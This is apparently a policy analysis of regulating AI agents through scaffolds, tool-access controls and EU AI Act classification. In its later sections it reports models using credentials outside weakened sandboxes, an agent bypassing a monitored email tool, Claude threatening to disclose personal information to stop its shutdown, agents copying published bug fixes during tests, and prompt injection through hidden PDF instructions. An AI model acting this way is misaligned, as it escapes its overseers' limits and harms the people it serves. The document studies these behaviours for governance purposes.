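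Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early case for looking beyond the model in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed ways to improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or running it in a scaffold. They estimated that most of these raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. They also expected such improvements to be hard to govern because so many people could make them.

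### What a scaffold adds to a model

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, divide a scaffold into three procedures. *C* builds the text that the model sees, *U* carries out the action that the model requests, and *T* determines when to stop. If *s* is the state of the task and π is the model, the scaffold repeats three operations until *T*(*s*) = 1:

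*c* = *C*(*s*), *a* ~ π(*c*), new *s* = *U*(*s*, *a*)

The "~" means that chance enters the model's choice of action *a*. For the invoice-paying agent, one turn of this loop could go as follows:

1. The scaffold assembles the model's input from the standing instructions, the list of tools, the current plan and as much of the history as fits.
2. The model returns a request, such as looking up a purchase order.
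3. The scaffold checks the request, routes it to the right tool and runs it. If the lookup fails, the scaffold tries again or passes the error to the model.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the history and updates the plan and the remaining budget.
5. If the task is finished or the budget has run out, the loop stops. Otherwise it starts again.

Memory matters because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the history gets too long, many scaffolds have the model summarise the older parts. When Wang and colleagues turned off this summarising for browser tasks such as resolving a denied insurance claim, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, fell from 44 percent to about 5 percent. The history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 attempts.

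Other parts of the scaffold help some models and not others. When the researchers removed the written plan that the scaffold displayed on every turn, GPT-OSS-120B typically stopped after 63 turns instead of about 176 and completed almost none of the browser tasks. Qwen did about as well on them without the plan. But when the tools were hidden behind a search function, Qwen made errors in nearly every attempt at a set of medical calculations. It found the right tool but called it incorrectly, so the scaffold rejected the call. Its score stayed the same, but it used three times as much text.

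A scaffold can also run several agents. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026), a working paper on EU law, calls the coordination of agents "orchestration". It includes dividing up the task, choosing an agent for each part, passing files and findings between agents, and resolving conflicts between their outputs. In the accounts department, one agent might read the invoices, another check them against purchase orders and a third review the payments. The scaffold could send the easy steps to a cheaper model from a different developer.

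### How much the scaffold changes results

In some published tests, the same model scores much higher with one scaffold than with another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code.

Part of such a gap may be chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o's score differed by 27 points between two scaffolds, but this was a difference of four tasks out of 15 and was not statistically significant. A poor connection between scaffold and benchmark can also distort the comparison. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a scaffold that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one.

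Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They then reran many of the same combinations unchanged to separate the scaffold's effect from chance. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, add file tools, long instructions and automatic summaries.

No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Some gaps were larger, but which scaffold did better depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

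Two other studies ran every model in every scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office, programming and other work tasks, once each. Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The point ranges in the table come from the published scores.

| Study | Effect of changing the scaffold | Effect of changing the model |
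|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, 45 hardest tasks | 4 to 14 points | 51 to 60 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 5 to 10 points for nine models, 39 for the tenth | 11 to 15 points in five scaffolds, 33 and 46 in the other two |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 percent of the variation, plus 12 percent from how well particular models and scaffolds fit together | 58 percent of the variation |

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar result from a regression across many benchmarks. The range between models is 5.2 times the range between scaffolds.

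The size of the model's effect depends on which models a study includes. Liu and Han tested models ranging from small open-weight ones to Claude Opus 5.5, so a large gap in scores was almost guaranteed. When two models are similar, the scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. In Yao and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GLM-5.3 by 2.9 points when both ran in Claude Code, but each model's score varied by more than 6 points across scaffolds.

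*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with the other studies. It analysed almost 30,000 attempts from nine benchmarks and could not tell whether models or scaffolds accounted for more of the lasting differences in performance. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so this is weak evidence that the two matter equally. The paper's findings on rankings are more useful to a regulator. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly dependable ranking, the benchmarks scored 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models alone. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident about which agent did better and still be wrong about which model is better.

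The gap in scores between scaffolds seems to shrink as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on programming tasks. Across scaffolds, they range from 23.2 to 38.8 percent for GPT-4o, from 33.6 to 53.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together. However, the scores come from different sources, and the Opus range covers only three scaffolds. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in more controlled tests, where models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76).

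A strong model might vary less partly because it has almost no tasks left to fail, but that can't be the only reason. Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in every run, which left at least seven unsolved. The scaffold still affects whether strong models finish a job. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Yao and colleagues' study, but the share of tasks it completed perfectly varied by 9 points across scaffolds.

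These benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent can do its work. Two scaffolds could score the same on processing invoices even if only one requires a person to approve large payments. The stronger argument for regulating scaffolds is therefore that they can control what an agent does.

### The case for rules on orchestration

Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards orchestration because agents together can create risks that none creates alone. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose advisory and trading agents must not share certain information. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks the trading agent for help with a task. The answer may leave the advisory agent with restricted information from both sides, although each agent stayed within its own permissions.

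Neither agent breaks a rule by itself, so better training of either model would not reliably prevent this, but software that monitors both agents' actions could. Kaptein and colleagues propose a check outside the agents that estimates the chance of a violation from who is acting, what has happened so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation. It could allow an agent to read the customer database and to email outsiders, but stop it from emailing outsiders just after reading the database. The proposal is plausible, but the paper includes no experiments.

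Model developers also can't foresee every configuration. OpenCode's poor results with one Qwen model coincided with answers that hit a length limit, after which OpenCode did not ask the model to continue. Nobody could have predicted that from the weights. A developer whose model runs in thousands of customers' scaffolds will miss many such combinations, including some that affect safety.

EU law puts few duties on the company that builds the scaffold. Hacker and Holweg point out that adding orchestration or tools to a model does not make a company the provider of a new model, because the weights stay the same. The agent counts as an AI system, but most duties on such systems apply only to listed high-risk uses. Their example is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. It fits none of the high-risk categories, and if it runs on a small enough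 model, the rules for the most capable models don't apply either.

Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* notes that the Act's list of attacks that system providers must guard against includes data poisoning but not prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a supplier's PDF.

One remedy Hacker and Holweg discuss is a new category for widely used general-purpose agents. Whoever assembled such an agent would have to assess and reduce its risks once, instead of leaving every customer to do it separately. Hacker and Holweg also present the main objection, that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which existing rules already cover. The benchmark evidence supports this objection for risks that depend on raw ability. The objection is much weaker for the bank, where the problem is how the agents share information.

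### Cheap, changeable software

The same benchmark results show that a rule on scaffolds would be hard to enforce. mini-SWE-agent does little more than pass the model's commands to a command line, yet it performs about as well as Claude Code. A company could evade the rule by writing a similar scaffold, with very little loss of performance, and a regulator could not count scaffolds the way the SALT negotiators counted missile silos.

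Scaffolds also change often. Liu and Han cite research that found popular scaffolds had more than two releases a day, so a regulator that took a month to approve a version would be about 60 versions behind. Many updates probably make no difference to what the agent can do. In the same research, 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant improvement in its score, although they nearly doubled the amount of text it used. A regulator could review only important changes, but someone would have to test every change to know which ones were important.

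Users can edit open-source scaffolds such as OpenCode and OpenClaw. A law could require the developers to include an approval step for payments, but any user with some programming skill could delete it. The duty would also have to fall on the company running the agent.

Some agents can change their own scaffolds. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes a small program to send email directly, bypassing the email tool that its owner monitors. They call this an emerging risk, since most business agents can't yet run code without restrictions. If a rule required inspection of the scaffold only at the point of sale, inspectors would miss anything the agent added later.

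### Whether the law could define a scaffold

The EU AI Act defines an AI system, but it leaves unclear how to treat additions to a model that don't amount to a complete system. Hacker and Holweg would count scaffolding as part of the system, which would place it under the Act's rules for AI systems rather than its rules for models. A rule specifically about scaffolds would still need to define them.

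Wang and colleagues' three procedures are too broad to define what a rule on scaffolds should cover. A chat window for cooking questions also builds the model's input, handles its output and stops, so it would count as a scaffold.

Kaptein and colleagues define agents more narrowly. In their account, a language model determines an agent's actions, their order and their number while the agent runs, whereas traditional automation follows a fixed sequence. This would exclude most existing business software, including a payroll program that performs the same ten steps every month, even if it used a model for one of those steps.

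However, the definition does not match how dangerous the software is very closely. A company could replace its invoice-paying agent with a fixed script that has a model read the bank details on each invoice and then always pays that account. The definition would no longer cover the software, even though a forged invoice could still send money to a fraudster. But it would still cover a museum's chatbot that chooses which of the museum's web pages to search.

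General-purpose tools also make it hard to define the scaffold. The command line that mini-SWE-agent uses is standard on most computers. If the definition includes every program that carries out a model's requests, command lines, web browsers and email programs become scaffolds once someone connects a model to them. A definition that leaves those programs out would cover little more than a short loop in mini-SWE-agent.

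A legislature could probably distinguish agent scaffolds from most fixed automation. To distinguish dangerous scaffolds from harmless ones, it would have to add a condition about something outside the scaffold, such as the agent's permissions.

### Testing the model with a scaffold attached

The EU has a compromise that needs no legal definition of a scaffold. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for developers of models with systemic risk and explicitly does not cover AI systems. But it expects developers to consider the software that others may foreseeably build around their models and the computing power available when the models run, partly because both can affect whether a model's safeguards work.

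The code also affects how developers test. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's capabilities, and their tests must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way they expect it to be used. The examples include scaffolding, tools and further training. To test for hacking, a developer might therefore give its model a command line, a memory and several hours to work, as a capable criminal would, instead of asking it questions in a chat window.

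Developers must complete a full risk assessment before they release the model. They also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when users get more access, and monitor the model after release. This resembles SALT II's type rule, which classified missiles by what they had done in flight tests.

Testing with one scaffold would not be enough. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models Yao and colleagues tested, scored 25.9 in a scaffold called Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode, so a developer that used only Goose would have badly underestimated it. Longer tests wouldn't solve this problem, since Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by no more than 0.10. They recommend testing each model in several scaffolds. For dangerous abilities, the highest score is probably the one to use, since a criminal can choose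 the best scaffold.

Developers usually choose the scaffolds for their own tests, and a weak scaffold makes the model look safer. Russia similarly chose the test flights that determined how its RS-26 missile was classified. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods helps somewhat, because outsiders can compare the developer's results with those from public scaffolds.

The code covers only some of the problems that make scaffolds worth regulating. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter puts no duties on a company that builds a powerful agent around a less capable model. Tests of a single model are also unlikely to reveal how the bank's two agents would interact.

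A developer also has to choose which tools to connect during a test, and that choice can matter more than the scaffold. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access. In 71 percent of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix for the bug from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access.

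## Attaching rules to tool access

A rule on tool access limits what an agent can do to outside systems, whichever model and scaffold it runs on. Such rules work well where the agent has to go through an institution that can refuse, such as a bank. They work less well when the agent has a general tool such as a web browser, when the harm comes from a series of individually harmless steps, or when the harm consists only of information.

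### How an agent reaches the bank

The invoice-paying agent needs three things to pay a supplier, and the payment leaves a fourth behind:

- An interface, here the part of the bank's software that accepts payment instructions from other programs.
- A credential, such as a password or digital key, which shows the bank that the instruction comes from the company.
- A permission, meaning what the bank lets that credential do. It might allow payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers on a list.
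- A record, such as the bank's ledger entry, which shows afterwards what happened.

A company can easily give an agent more permission than it meant to. If the agent uses the finance director's login, it can do everything the director can, including adding new suppliers. A separate login with a lower limit costs little and removes most of that risk.

The company could instead write "never pay a new account" in the agent's standing instructions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such an instruction only makes the payment less likely, because the model may misread it or an attacker may get the model to ignore it. A login that can't add suppliers prevents the payment.

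Other organisations control access to other kinds of effect:

| Gatekeeper | What an agent might ask for | When the gatekeeper could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | A payment | The amount is over the limit or the account is new |
| Cloud host | Deletion of a database | The login has permission only to read it |
| Email or software platform | A connection to a user's account | The user hasn't approved the program |
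| Laboratory supplier | An order for biological material | The supplier can't verify the buyer |

All four can refuse an action before it happens. This matters most for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, because a record of a payment doesn't recover the money.

### Governing actions rather than agents

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes leaving the agent free to plan and controlling only high-risk acts, such as those it can't undo. The idea comes from how institutions treat powerful professionals. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration, each vouched for by a different authority.

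Under this proposal the agent would not hold the bank login. A separate program, the "hub", would hold it and pay only when it had the right evidence. Salfeld-Nebgen's examples are prescribing drugs and releasing software, but the same steps would work for an invoice:

1. The agent tells the hub that it wants to pay a supplier $8,400. The hub issues a random identifier for this payment and lists the evidence it needs.
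2. The agent collects the evidence. The purchasing system confirms the order, the warehouse confirms the delivery, a payee-checking service confirms that the account belongs to the supplier, and a manager approves the amount. Each signs its answer with its own digital key and includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent passes the answers to the hub. The hub checks that the signatures are genuine, that every answer carries the right identifier, and that none is missing or out of date.
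4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the facts, so the same facts always produce the same decision. Unless the rule permits the payment, the hub refuses it.
5. The hub makes the payment, or gives the agent a permit for that payment alone. It adds the decision to a log in which changing an old entry would invalidate every later one.

The company is protected even if a forged invoice with a fraudster's account number fools the model, because the account check fails and the hub refuses to pay. The agent can't forge the missing answer, because it doesn't have the payee-checking service's key, and it can't reuse last month's answer, because the identifier is different.

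This approach depends on the evidence being true. The hub can confirm who signed an answer but not whether the answer is correct. If a fraudster has persuaded an employee to change the supplier's details in the records that the payee-checking service uses, every check will pass. Facts can also change between the check and the payment, and the expiry time only shortens that gap.

Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal lets each organisation decide which actions need evidence. A law would need its own list of those actions, and the list might not cover new kinds of action, as New START's definitions did not cover new kinds of weapon. The proposal comes with only a proof-of-concept program, so nobody knows how well it would work in a busy accounts department.

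The cost would depend mostly on how often a person has to approve something. If a company pays 2,000 invoices a month and a manager spends three minutes on each, approval takes 100 hours a month. If only the largest 5 percent need approval, it takes five hours. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers who face too many requests, or too much text under time pressure, may simply approve everything. Requiring fewer approvals would therefore probably be safer as well as cheaper, provided the automatic checks on the other payments are good.

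### Identifiers and rules on the user interface

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's requests that shows the recipient which agent sent them and, ideally, who is responsible for that agent. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) groups identifiers with other infrastructure outside the agent, such as separate channels for agents' activity and ways to verify that a person has delegated authority to an agent.

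With identifiers, a bank could set lower limits for agents than for employees, and could suspend one agent without locking out the whole company. But an identifier wouldn't show that an invoice is genuine. If it names the model, it becomes wrong when the company switches models. An identifier for the company would stay correct but give the bank less information about the agent. An agent that logs in through a web browser with an employee's password also looks like the employee, so a bank that required identifiers would still have to tell agents from people.

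Feng and colleagues themselves propose rules on the user interface, the screens through which a person sees and controls an agent. They studied 22 agent systems and found six designs that a law could require:

- The agent shows its reasoning, plans and actions step by step.
- The user can interrupt the agent or take over.
- The agent works on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, only while the user watches.
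- The user can set rules, for example about which actions need approval.
- The user can read and edit the agent's memory.
- The screen shows that the agent is in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, and whether the sandbox is still intact.

Laws that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails are one precedent. A rule about the user interface can also force changes to the agent itself, since a developer can't offer a working stop button without building an agent that stops cleanly. Feng and colleagues would start with the designs that developers have the least commercial reason to adopt. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning, but few show the condition of its sandbox.

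These rules assume that someone is paying attention. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that people told to watch an agent may get distracted, that the reasoning shown on screen may not match what the model is doing, and that an agent may nudge its user towards approval. The rules work much better for a personal assistant that books travel while its user watches than for an agent that pays invoices overnight when no one is watching. With the forged invoice, the hub would block the payment, an identifier would help the bank trace it afterwards, and a stop button would help only if someone noticed in time.

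### Whether other harms resemble a bank transfer

The argument for regulating tool access has three premises: an agent can do harm only through an effect outside the model, someone already controls the places where such effects happen, and existing law already applies there. All three hold for a bank transfer but fit many other harms less well.

A model's output can cause some harms just by reaching a reader. The AlienChat developers went to court over text that their app produced without needing a bank login. A model could explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous through the same kind of chat window that a cooking site uses. A rule on tool access would miss that explanation unless it counted the chat window as a tool, in which case it would cover practically every model. A laboratory supplier might still stop the reader from buying materials, but a leaked medical history does damage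 without any further step.

General tools cause a different problem. Permission to use a command line covers both listing a computer's files and erasing them, so a regulator who knows only that an agent has this permission knows little about what it can do. The regulator would also have to ask which computer the command line runs on and which credentials are stored there.

A series of steps can do harm even if no single step would, as when an agent reads a customer database and then emails someone outside the company. Ordinary access controls can't prevent this, because they allow or forbid each kind of action regardless of what the agent has already done.

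Salfeld-Nebgen's hub has the same weakness. It can require proof of an earlier step, such as the release of a new patient's medical records before a prescription. But Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that it would not stop an agent that splits a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps. Russia allegedly did much the same with its 9M729 missile by combining two series of tests that could each pass as legal.

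#### Who is in a position to refuse

A gatekeeper is most useful when the whole effect passes through it. A bank can add up twenty small payments and notice that together they exceed the limit, but if the agent spreads them over three banks, each bank sees only its own share. Similarly, in the database example, the database's host sees only that data was read, and the email provider sees only the email.

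When an agent uses a web browser, the website has to be the gatekeeper. The browser's maker can't easily tell whether a click pays an invoice or books a dental appointment, but the bank can. With a command line on the company's own computer, there may be no outsider who can refuse an action. If the agent deletes the only copy of the company's accounts, only the company could have refused, and it had already given the agent permission.

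When harm comes only from the information a model provides, the model's supplier is often best placed to control access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of access. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's filters block a request, a different model answers it, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This arrangement controls access to the model rather than the model's access to tools, and it works only while the supplier keeps the weights private.

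#### What existing law covers

Sector law has the advantage of usually applying to the act, whatever tool someone used. A payment made through a browser is still a payment, just like one made through the bank's programming interface. Gardhouse and colleagues list agency, contract, tort and labour law among the fields that agents already affect. Banking and medical law are already in force, while they note that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

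Many of these laws are designed for decisions made by a person. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. The payer can still go ahead. This is sensible when an accountant reads the warning and telephones the supplier, but an agent might dismiss the warning. Banks could refuse mismatched payments from agents if they knew which payments came from agents.

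Law handles a series of steps better than access controls do, because a court can judge the result. If an agent combines two permitted actions and leaks confidential data, the company may have broken data protection law even though no software stopped the agent. But the court acts after the leak, and the law has large gaps for harms that come purely from information, since much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon is legal to publish.

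### What Anthropic's sandbox tests show

Tool access alone doesn't seem to determine what a model does. Anthropic came close to testing this when it deliberately weakened its sandboxes and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside them. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a test with more than 1,800 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 did so 39 percent of the time and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1 percent of the time.

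The models had openings available in both cases, so the difference suggests that the model matters a great deal. But neither could have used anything outside a sandbox that had no opening. The two causes multiply. Suppose a company runs thousands of jobs in sandboxes, 100 of the sandboxes have an opening, and the models behave as they did in the test:

| Sandboxes with an opening | Expected uses by Mythos 5 | Expected uses by Mythos 5.2 |
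|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching to the newer model helps about as much as closing 90% of the openings, and doing both helps far more than either alone. Multiplying the two effects is a simplification, because a more capable model may also find openings that a weaker one would miss.

Siren, a separate Anthropic test, allows a cleaner comparison because every model faced the same set of more than 1,700 scenarios. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that each scenario combines a routine task with something outside the sandbox that would help finish it. Mythos 5 used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in 25.8 percent of scenarios. The rate was 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6 and 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models.

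Those four newer models still reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. Whether this matters depends on what is there. An agent that finds a bank login and doesn't use it has done no damage, but one that opens a payroll file has already seen everyone's salary. Access to confidential information is often harmful in itself, so the low misuse figures are less reassuring in those cases.

Instructions also made a large difference. When Anthropic described the sandbox to the models and listed six rules, including to stop and report when a task needed something they hadn't been given, every model became 68 to 96 percent less likely to reach outside it. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by 6 points at most. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.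 A company that tells its agent it has full control of a computer may therefore be widening the agent's access in practice without changing any permissions.

These rates don't measure the risk in ordinary use, because the scenarios were deliberately tempting and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models did better, but it thinks training on boundaries may have helped, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

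Some of the improvement might also come from models recognising a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting how often this happens but hardly estimating how much it changes behaviour. In Anthropic's general audits, the belief that it was being tested appeared to influence a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. That increase looks too small to explain a twelvefold difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but the audits used different scenarios, so they can't rule out this explanation.

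The tests give regulators a reason to check what an agent can reach as well as what its owner meant to allow. The two can differ by accident, as in the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which test environments were mistakenly online. Access limits also have the advantage of staying in place when a company changes models. If the invoice-paying company replaced a model that behaves like Mythos 5.2 with one that behaves like Mythos 5, its agent would become much more likely to use a login it had not been given, but the bank's payment limit would stay the same.

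## Attaching rules to the deployed agent

The EU's AI Act covers AI agents as whole systems, but most of its duties for systems apply only to agents meant for certain sensitive uses, and those duties don't start until December 2027. The Act is also hard to apply to unreleased agents. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into the computer systems of real organisations, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers such tests.

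### How the EU AI Act classifies an agent

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents fit this definition. They quote the European Commission's reasoning that an agent is a system because it contains at least a general-purpose model and usually has an interface.

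An agent usually comes under two sets of rules. One set binds the model's developer, who has extra duties if the model exceeds the EU's compute threshold. The European Commission can also impose these duties for a model below the threshold, and its *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A model's legal status may therefore depend on what it can do as part of an agent.

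The other set of rules covers the system and depends mainly on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to minimal risk. Most duties apply only at the "high-risk" level, which a system can reach in two ways:

- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU safety law covers and that needs an outside assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example.
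- Its provider intends it for a listed use in one of eight areas. Examples are sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan.

Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the list, so the invoice-paying agent would normally stay out of the high-risk category even if it could pay out a million dollars at a time. An agent that sorts job applications is normally high-risk, even if all it can do is rank the files in a folder. This is partly deliberate, because the list is meant to protect health, safety and people's rights, and a company can look after its own money. But it makes the category a poor guide to how much an agent can do. If the invoice-paying agent emails suppliers, the Act's separate transparency rules may apply, since the European Commission says they cover agents that interact with people.

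The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks continuously, declare how accurate it is, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. Providers usually classify their own systems, and no regulator has to approve the result before sale. Classification is often difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. An agent that trains a company's staff on the job might or might not count as part of a vocational training institution. An agent that reads leases might become high-risk if a lease ends up in court, because it would then be doing something close to evaluating evidence for a judge.

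None of these duties apply yet. They will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The EU postponed them largely because the technical standards meant to spell them out were late. Until they take effect, a company can let an agent rank job applicants without meeting any of the Act's high-risk requirements, although data protection and employment law still apply.

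### General-purpose agents and changes of use

Intended use is an awkward test for agents, because one agent can do almost any office task. Suppose the company buys its invoice-paying agent from a software supplier, and a year later the personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. If writing "not for recruitment" in the terms of service were enough to keep the agent out of the high-risk category, every supplier would do so.

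The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) addressed this problem in May. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the relevant paragraph, number 12. If a supplier presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially to feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the supplier's advertising promotes it.

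Some in the industry object that this would make almost every general-purpose system high-risk, because these systems will do high-risk tasks if asked. The newsletter writer abeldantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, replies that paragraph 12 depends on how the supplier presents the system, and that a supplier can avoid the category by genuinely excluding high-risk uses. That is a fair reading of the text, but many suppliers advertise their products for recruitment or legal research, and DLA Piper warns that excluding high-risk uses consistently across all their materials may be difficult. A supplier that wants to avoid the duties may have to give up some customers.

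Under the draft, adding a person who approves the agent's decisions doesn't change the classification, because the system's purpose stays the same, as Mondaq's *Commission draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* explains. Splitting the work between several tools isn't enough to avoid the classification either. If one sub-agent extracts data from CVs, another scores them and a third schedules the interviews, the provider has to consider whether together they shape the hiring decision.

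*High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), a legal blog post, notes that the rule on splitting still lets a provider treat parts as separate systems if they are genuinely separable. A tool that only schedules interviews could stay outside the high-risk category. It may be hard to say where one part ends in an agent that passes its notes from one step to the next.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

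#### Who becomes the provider

In June 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states approved an amendment on changes of use. If a company changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, the company becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and give the company enough technical access to test the system. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one.

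Together, the amendment and paragraph 12 seem to produce three outcomes when the personnel department starts ranking applicants:

| How the supplier presented the agent | Who is the provider | What the supplier owes |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any office task, with no consistent exclusions | Supplier | All the duties of a high-risk provider |
| For invoices, with nothing said about other uses | Company | Help for the company |
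| For invoices, with a clear statement against high-risk uses | Company | Nothing under these rules |

The last row costs the supplier the least, so most suppliers of specialised agents will probably write the statement. The result is fair to the company, which ignored a warning, but less fair to the job applicants, because the company would have to show that the agent is accurate and that people can oversee it, with no right to information from the firm that built it. If the company took these duties seriously, it would probably buy a product made for recruitment instead, which may be what the legislators wanted. But it might also keep using the agent regardless, and an authority would have to discover the use before it could act.

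### The case for regulating the agent in its setting

A rule on the deployed agent can take into account the model, scaffold, tools and surroundings together. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that shows why this might matter. In a simulated company, Claude had a broad goal, such as promoting American industry, and access to internal emails. It learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it also found unrelated personal information. It threatened to disclose that information unless the managers cancelled the shutdown.

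The willingness to make the threat came from the model, but the setting supplied everything else. In the cooking site's chat window, the same model would have had no mailbox to read and nothing to disclose. A rule on tool access might not have helped either, since reading email was part of the job. To foresee the danger, someone had to consider the goal, the mailbox and its contents together.

The firm that runs an agent is usually in the best position to reduce its risks, since some appear only when the agent has particular tools in a particular setting. For example, the firm can see that the agent shares a mailbox with the personnel department and move the agent to a different mailbox.

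However, the Act puts most of its system duties on the provider. The provider of a high-risk system must build in human oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and suspend it if serious risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the deployer to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. A company that buys a recruitment agent might therefore be able to leave the provider's approval screen switched off.

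Some of the provider's duties also fit agents badly. The Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and to let people reverse the system's output. Stopping an agent halfway through a task may leave things worse than letting it finish, and nobody can reverse an email that the recipient has already read. The duties on accuracy are also hard to apply. A company can measure how often an agent copies an applicant's qualifications correctly, but there is no agreed answer to which of two good applicants should rank first, or for most of the open-ended work that makes agents useful.

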